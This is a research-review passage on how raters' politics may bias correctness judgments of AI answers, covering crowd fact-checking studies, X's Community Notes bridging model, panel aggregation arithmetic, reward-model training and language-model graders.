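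The statements were often obscure. An American worker probably had no opinion on whether scrapping Australia's carbon tax would save each household $550 a year, and may never have heard of Tony Abbott, who made the claim. A rater's politics has little effect when the rater has no prior belief and doesn't know which side the claim favours. But unfamiliarity alone does not remove partisan bias, which was large in the experiments with little-known research findings, presumably because anyone could see which party those findings suited.

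Searching might also have helped, since a quick search can settle how states rank by access to prekindergarten. But the workers can't have searched very hard. They earned $1.50 for the job, a fee the researchers set to match at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That allows about 12 minutes for eleven statements, a background survey and three reasoning puzzles, or less than a minute per statement. None of the workers looked past the first page of search results, and they cited Wikipedia and YouTube most often. Every worker had to search, so the study can't show how they would have rated the statements without searching.

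If searching kept politics out of these workers' judgments, it might do the same for people who rate AI answers and are allowed to use a search engine. If obscurity was the reason, the result won't carry over to answers about guns, vaccines or climate change, because raters already know which side those answers favour.

### Other biases in the same kind of work

Factors other than politics also bias crowd fact-checkers. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, looked for signs of bias in existing public data, then collected new judgments to test what they found. Workers generally overestimated how truthful statements were. Their errors also varied with their belief in science, their overconfidence, and the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something by how much one likes it.

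Effects attributed to the affect heuristic may be partisan bias. A worker who dislikes a politician and marks down everything that politician says will look partisan in one analysis and emotional in another. The same remedy, such as hiding the speaker's name, might work in both cases.

Draws and colleagues report that workers' biases sometimes made their judgments more accurate. This follows from the workers' general leniency. Suppose a worker tends to rate statements one step too high on a six-step scale, but takes off a step for politicians they dislike. That worker will match the fact-checkers on the disliked politicians and be too generous to everyone else. A developer who compared the worker's accuracy on the two groups would conclude that the worker judges opponents best. If the developer then trained the worker to be less lenient overall, the political bias would make the worker's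 ratings of opponents' statements less accurate.

Practice may help with some of this. Soprano's (2023) doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas*, which builds on a series of these crowd studies, reports that workers' judgments improved over time in studies that followed the same people. But getting better at telling true from false won't necessarily make workers less partisan, as the more able respondents in the headline studies showed.

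### Political slant in AI answers

In the largest study of how people whose politics are known view AI answers, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people in the United States then rated the political slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

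Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought it was stronger. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that the ranking changed quickly, with Grok ranked as the most left-leaning in a later round that covered models released by late summer 2025.

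These ratings of slant don't show that the answers were wrong. Asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, one of Alibaba's models argued for abolition on grounds of fairness and the value of human life. A respondent could accept every factual statement in that answer and still call it slanted, because it left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime. An answer can also be badly wrong and still seem balanced, as many people might find a chatbot neutral if it said that climate scientists are evenly divided over whether humans are warming the planet.

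Hall makes the same point in Harrison's article and describes plans to test answers to questions where the facts are clear. Hall suggests that respondents may see a plain statement of fact as biased. If so, the Republicans who see more slant in chatbots would probably also mark more of the chatbots' true answers as incorrect when those answers conflict with their views. This is a guess, because the study had not yet been done when Hall raised the possibility.

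The study's quality ratings are closer to what a reward model learns from. Hall reports that Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted answers. But all three groups gave much higher marks to answers that came out as unslanted. Training on these ratings would therefore push a model mainly towards neutral answers, and to a lesser extent towards whichever party had more raters.

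The preference for neutral answers may be a little exaggerated. Someone who dislikes an answer for any reason may call it both slanted and poor, which would make slanted answers look worse than they are. The preference also concerns questions with no correct answer. If raters favored balance on whether vaccines cause autism, they would reward a mistaken answer that gives both sides equal weight.

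### True-or-false verdicts on AI-written news

Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* reports an experiment at LUISS University in Rome in which 76 participants judged whether each of 30 short news items was true, with no source shown. The items concerned immigration, the economy, gay and transgender rights, and Europe's ties with NATO and the EU. Seven in ten were true. As an incentive to be accurate, participants earned €5 for each correct verdict among three of theirs chosen at random.

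Manghi recorded each participant's position on each of the four issues rather than using a single left-right scale. People wrote all of the first ten items. ChatGPT wrote the false items in the second ten, but participants didn't know this. The last ten again included false items by ChatGPT, and each item came with a message giving an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The AI was Grok, but participants learned neither its name nor how reliable it was.

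The last column of the table covers participants with the most extreme views on an issue. It compares items where their politics favored the wrong verdict with items where their politics favored the right one.

| Items | Correct verdicts | Extra errors when politics pointed the wrong way (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82% | 13 |
| False items written by ChatGPT | 84% | 3 |
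| The same, with an AI's estimate of truth | 80% | 30 |

Averaged over all 30 items, the gap was about 16 points for people with the most extreme views. For people with views of average strength, it was about 6 points, a little less than the usual gap on headlines. The gap remained despite payment, a high rate of true items and fairly easy questions.

The 30 is surprising because an independent estimate of whether an item is true ought to reduce the influence of politics, yet the political gap grew. Participants also rejected more true items than in the second round (12% of all verdicts, compared with 8%), though that increase could be due to chance. Manghi suggests that seeing an AI at work made people more suspicious, and that they directed this suspicion at claims they disliked.

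I would not lean on the 30 too much in the case of a sample this small.

Everyone completed the three rounds in the same order, and each round used different items, so the last ten items may have been more divisive. Manghi's result remained after adjusting for topic, political direction and position within the round, but those adjustments can't account for every difference between items. Participants also seem to have ignored the AI's less decisive estimates whether or not these suited their politics, which doesn't look like partisan distrust of the AI. As Manghi says, the political gap could come from prior beliefs or uneven attention as easily as from a wish to defend one's side.

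### Judging headlines with an AI's help

In other experiments, an AI fact-checked headlines and researchers asked people about those headlines. The first large one was reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 American survey respondents. About half judged the headlines' accuracy, and the others said which they would share. The fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now very old, and the researchers ran that part of the experiment in March 2023.

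ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only 3, called 4 false and was unsure about 13. Respondents who saw its fact-checks were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than respondents who saw none. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 percentage points. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, although the researchers collected those data a year later.

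DeVerna and colleagues found little sign that these main results depended on whether a headline suited the respondent's party. But respondents who could choose whether to see the fact-checks were significantly less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about when those headlines didn't suit their party. This held whether or not they chose to look. It fits the idea that politics influences people's judgments more when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

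The 15% success rate on true headlines is out of date. He and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool, and their chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines correctly. Participants' trust in a true headline rose by about one point on a five-point scale when a chatbot correctly confirmed it, and fell by about as much when a chatbot wrongly rejected it.

In the second of their two experiments, participants chose a chatbot after seeing which news outlets it drew on. Among liberals, 89% chose the left-leaning one, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Before using the chatbots, the two groups trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. Afterwards, conservatives trusted them slightly less than liberals did. This could be a political reaction, but the right-leaning chatbot also made more mistakes on true headlines, so conservatives may just have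 received worse information. Either way, raters who choose their own AI assistant could end up disagreeing about answers they would otherwise have judged alike.

On the social network X, volunteers rate the notes that other users, and now AI systems, attach to misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that raters considered AI-written notes more helpful than human-written ones, but the difference was smaller among raters who leaned right.

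### What nobody seems to have measured

No published study seems to have recorded both raters' politics and their verdicts on whether AI answers about climate, guns, vaccines or economics are correct. Four studies come close. *Cultivating Pluralism* recorded its raters' politics but avoided questions of fact. Wang and colleagues collected thousands of correctness ratings but did not report the raters' politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison had people of known politics discuss economics with ChatGPT, but measured whether they changed their minds rather than whether they thought its answers were correct. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall knew their raters' politics and showed them AI answers, but asked about slant and quality rather than correctness.

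The missing experiment is simple. Raters from both parties would judge the same correct and incorrect AI answers, with half of each kind favouring each party. Researchers would compute d′ and c separately for answers that favour the rater's own party and answers that favour the other, as others have done for headlines.

The hardest part would be establishing the reference labels. In *@Grok Is This True?*, human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. The researchers would do better to start with answers whose correctness is beyond reasonable dispute and add contested ones separately. They could still measure the threshold gap on the contested answers, because the gap depends much less on the labels than d′ does.

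Until someone runs it, the case that politics shifts correctness ratings of AI answers has to be put together from neighbouring results:

| Link in the argument | Status | Who the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People call congenial statements true more readily than uncongenial ones | Observed | Survey respondents, and crowd fact-checkers in La Barbera and colleagues' study |
| The shift persists when people are paid for accuracy | Observed | Survey respondents and participants in Manghi's experiment |
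| The shift persists when people must search for evidence and cite it | Untested by comparison with a group that doesn't search | Crowd fact-checkers |
| A person's party changes how good they think an AI answer is | Observed, on questions of value | Survey respondents |
| A person's politics changes whether they mark an AI answer correct | Inferred | Nobody yet |
| The shift is as large for AI answers as for headlines | Inferred, with reasons to expect it to be smaller or larger | Nobody yet |

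The fifth link is a fairly safe inference, because the shift has appeared with headlines, statistics, vaccine claims and politicians' statements, and there is no obvious reason why chatbot text would be different. The sixth is much less safe. Professional raters can look things up and could lose their jobs over bad ratings, which should reduce the shift. But AI answers often lack a source and contain errors that are hard to spot, which should increase it.

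## How individual ratings become one label

Developers often collect several ratings of the same answer and combine them into one label, most simply by taking the majority verdict. Combining ratings removes a lot of random error, because one rater's careless "correct" offsets another's careless "incorrect". Political bias in the ratings doesn't cancel this way if most raters lean in the same direction.

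### A panel of 101 raters

Suppose 101 raters judge a false claim about handgun bans without seeing one another's verdicts. The claim is hard to judge, so their d′ is only 0.2, far below the average of 1.19 for headlines. Raters who find the claim congenial have an acceptance threshold of −0.15, and the others have one of +0.15, the same modest bias as in the earlier example.

The earlier formula for z(F) gives 0.05 for raters who find the claim congenial, so 52% of them accept it, and −0.25 for the others, so 40% accept it.

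| Raters on the panel | Panels whose majority calls the false claim true |
|---|---|
| All find it congenial | 66% |
| Two-thirds find it congenial | 34% |
| Evenly mixed | 21% |
| One-third find it congenial | 12% |
| All find it uncongenial | 2% |

A 12-point difference between individuals becomes a 64-point difference between panels, because 52% is just above half and 40% is well below it. The rows for uneven panels are probably the most realistic. With the two-to-one ratio of left- to right-leaning raters in *Cultivating Pluralism*, a false claim that suits the left would win a majority almost three times as often as an equally hard false claim that suits the right.

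Adding raters to a one-sided panel makes its majority more likely to be wrong. With 1,001 raters who all find the claim congenial, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time, while an evenly mixed panel of that size is wrong less than 1% of the time.

The mix of raters hardly matters when the question is easier. If d′ is 1.2, only 33% of the raters who like the false claim accept it, and a panel made up only of these raters is wrong about one time in 10,000. When the two thresholds are equally far from zero, the majority vote of a one-sided panel tends to be wrong only if partisan bias is larger than d′.

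Balancing a panel cancels opposite biases but not a bias that both sides share. The American respondents who judged political headlines for Hubeny and colleagues were strict overall. A rater with their average scores would accept about 58% of true headlines that suited their politics and 33% of true headlines that didn't. The average of these rates is below half, so the majority would reject a typical true headline in about four in five balanced panels of 101 such raters.

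These calculations also assume that raters make their mistakes independently. If their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, n raters are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 101 raters are equivalent to about nine, and the evenly mixed panel gets the hard claim wrong about 40% of the time instead of 21%. Raters who open the same misleading search result, or get the same wrong answer from a chatbot, could easily have verdicts this correlated.

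### Balanced panels against fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested balanced panels on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out, many because they looked potentially false. The panels consisted of 1,128 American crowd workers from MTurk, who each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles, with up to 30 minutes for each in the initial trial.

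All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62 (0.56 on political articles). When crowd workers could see the publisher's name, the average score of a balanced panel of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 workers, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly higher than the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers.

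That comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it is, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one fact-checker's score and so easier to match. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as much as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.72 with their average, compared with 0.66 for the crowd. The crowd's result is still impressive for untrained people who did no research, and ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

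The crowd did worse on articles the fact-checkers disagreed about, as we would expect if those articles were harder. A panel of 26 classified 83% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% when they were not.

Panels of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more closely than panels of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced panels. Adding Republicans therefore did little to reduce accuracy, and it protects a developer against the charge of hiring only one side. Choosing only workers with more political knowledge or higher scores on a reasoning test didn't significantly improve a panel of 26, but it roughly halved the number of workers needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

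Allen and colleagues expect partisan biases to cancel out in a balanced panel because the biases are probably symmetrical, but they note that this requires two sides of similar size. If one group is much larger, averaging can turn the majority's mistakes about a minority into official labels. Correlations also don't reveal the shared strictness described above, because they would be the same if a panel marked every article one point too low.

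### A rule that requires agreement across the divide

In Community Notes, volunteers on X write and rate notes on misleading posts. The system uses an approach called bridging rather than a majority vote, so X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The early ratings show why a simple vote would have been a problem. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarises a study by Allen, Martel and Rand of the pilot version, called Birdwatch:

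| Share of fact-checks rated helpful | Written by Democrats | Written by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republican raters | 25.9% | 87.1% |

These gaps are far larger than the difference of about ten points that politics usually makes to ratings of headlines. However, volunteers chose what to rate, and people who reacted strongly to a note were probably more likely to rate it. The volunteers' choice of targets was still useful despite partisan motives. At least one professional fact-checker agreed with them on 86% of 57 tweets they had flagged as misleading.

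Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model that X uses to find agreement across the divide. It predicts each rating, where helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on the same line, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for leniency and viewpoint. The model estimates the positions from the ratings, without data on raters' political party, by placing people close together if they rate the same notes similarly. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some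 further checks.

An invented example shows how this differs from an average. Ninety raters sit at +1 on the line and ten sit at −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. They rate two notes:

| | Average rating at +1 | Average rating at −1 | Overall average | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Bridging note | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

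The partisan note has the higher average rating only because most of the raters share its viewpoint. The model attributes much of their support to that shared viewpoint, which leaves the note with an iₙ of 0.30, too low for publication, while the bridging note easily qualifies.

In practice the model also shrinks its estimates towards zero, and it shrinks iₙ most when a note has few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary "not helpful" ratings. With 100 ratings, the bridging note's score would fall from 0.53 to 0.48, which is still high enough for X to publish it. With only ten equally favourable ratings, the score would fall to 0.28, and X would not publish the note.

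### Notes that never appear

The published notes seem reliable. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But X publishes only about 9% of the notes that volunteers propose, and those appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, publishes 6%. Many of the unpublished notes presumably deserve to be rejected, but *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US presidential election never reached users.

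Such a rule loses true claims, as the panel example shows. Suppose the panel has 51 raters from each side and accepts a claim only if a majority of each group accepts it. On hard questions (d′ = 0.2), it accepts about 5% of false claims, compared with 21% under a simple majority, but only 36% of true claims, compared with 79%. On easier questions, the rule loses almost no true claims.

Some notes on X go unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met every other condition of X's core model and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. He then tested a rule that would publish a note if its evidence was at least as strong as that behind five notes X had already published, with some safeguards. Over about ten months of data, the rule would have added 35,945 notes. Raters whom X had chosen at random found these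 helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X did publish. But the looser rule is easier to abuse, since five coordinated accounts could get 18% of their chosen notes published instead of 4%.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes attracted many more ratings once they were visible. Raters with views like the note author's became more supportive, and those with opposing views became more hostile. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

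A single line may also be too simple. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also divided them little on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the latter may simply have been less helpful. For developers, the second divide is a particular concern with vaccine questions, because a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still consist mostly of people who trust health agencies, or mostly of people who don't.

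### When agreement earns rewards

Developers also have to decide which raters to keep, and agreement with the majority is an appealing test. Community Notes adopted such a test in September 2022, when it made volunteers' permission to write notes depend on how well their ratings matched the final outcomes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change.

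The share of raters on the smaller side of the model's line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved towards the centre. In a fixed group of 1,202 volunteers, the correlation between ratings and how well a note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues think that people in the minority had started to predict the majority's verdict and vote for it, rather than becoming less partisan. The system also opened to many more users in late 2022, which could explain part of the change, but volunteers who had been active before the new rule shifted more than those who joined afterwards.

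A developer who pays raters to match the majority, or drops those who don't, may see agreement rise while the ratings become less informative. Combining ratings improves accuracy only when each rater adds a separate judgment. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose verdicts are consistent after their model accounts for each rater's viewpoint, even if those raters regularly disagree with the majority. In their tests, this improved predictions of ratings that had not been used to fit the model.

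### From rating shares to a reward model

A reward model doesn't need a majority verdict. Developers usually train it on comparisons between two answers, using the Bradley–Terry rule, which Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, states in this form:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where A and B in the exponents stand for the two answers' reward scores. If a share p of raters prefers answer A, the model fits their ratings best when the gap between the scores is

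A − B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose answer A makes the false claim about handgun bans, answer B contradicts it, and raters who accept the claim prefer A. A's score is 0.08 higher than B's if 52% of raters prefer A, and 0.41 lower if 40% do.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard formula for how training on these scores changes an AI system's answers. Training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(β × gap), where β is the strength of the training. The last column below assumes an invented strength of 10 and a system that gives the two answers equally often before training.

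| Raters | Share preferring the false answer | Score gap | How often the trained system gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find it congenial | 52% | +0.08 | 69% |
| Evenly mixed | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| All find it uncongenial | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

Strong training therefore turns a slight preference into a near-certain one, much as a large panel does. Real reward models are rarely trained on many ratings of the same pair. They learn patterns across thousands of pairs, so one unusual rating matters little, but a slant that recurs in the ratings of many answers about guns could have much the same effect as in the table.

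### Political lean without political raters

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, give a reason to be careful about attributing a reward model's political bias to the people who supplied the ratings. They used GPT-3.5 to help write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and checked which one reward models scored higher. Three existing models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all favoured the left-leaning statements.

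The researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three sizes of model and four datasets, which covered scientific facts, claims checked against Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new models also scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The models leaned strongly left on labour unions but leaned right on taxes and the death penalty.

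Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, which can't account for much because they found it in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. The second was that the wording of true and false statements might have given the models a misleading cue. A very simple model that uses only short runs of words learned a similar lean from the everyday facts, but not consistently from the other three datasets.

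The lean could instead come from the language model that developers build the reward model on. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on identical preference data but different base models. Those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and friendship. This shows that raters aren't the only source of a reward model's values, though the difference isn't one between left and right. Fulay and colleagues' new models were all built on one family, Pythia, so they could have inherited the same lean from it.

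*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, that the usual goals of AI training, such as avoiding harm, overlap with left-leaning principles. That explanation fits poorly with models trained only on facts and with the reversal on taxes. On a few topics, such as whether humans are warming the planet, the left-leaning statement may also be closer to the scientific evidence. If so, a model that learned to reward truth would favour it with good reason.

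Even the direction of the political lean depends on how it is measured. Elle compared seven reward models' preferences with Americans' answers to opinion surveys and found the closest match with Southerners and people with less formal education, groups not usually associated with the left. Both studies included UltraRM and a model from OpenAssistant, so a difference in models doesn't fully explain the different results. The tests also differed, since one scored paired slogans and the other compared preferences with the distribution of survey answers. Neither test can show whether raters judged facts in a partisan way.

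### Language models as graders

Some developers replace raters with language models, which are cheap and avoid the need to recruit people from both parties. But several model graders can share the same bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three models, chosen to span the political range the researchers had observed, to score how far answers leaned left (positive) or right (negative). The graders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. On average, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62, and a balanced one 15.5, and their scores for the balanced answer differed very little. If that answer really was balanced, which is uncertain, all three graders scored it too far left, and adding up their scores would not have removed the error.

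Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a different shared error when three small open models labelled 280 tweets about abortion. The human reference labels classed 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion. One model labelled 27.9% that way and the other two 43.9%, and all three labelled too many tweets as taking neither side. Prompting the models to reason before answering raised one model's figure to 53.9% but lowered another's. Prompting them to consider safety and fairness made two of the three perform worse.

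These models are far weaker than the best current ones, and their task was to judge what a tweet's author thought, not whether a claim was true. A grader with the same habit might mark down a blunt, correct answer on vaccine safety and prefer a vaguer one, but Kotte didn't test that.

A grader's totals can be right even when many of its individual labels are wrong. In the audit, one model labelled 43.0% of another set of tweets as hate speech, the same share as in the reference labels, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones. Kotte recommends measuring each kind of error against a sample of human labels before using a model at scale. For contested facts, that sample should come from raters on both sides, and the developer should compare the grader's errors on answers that favour each side.
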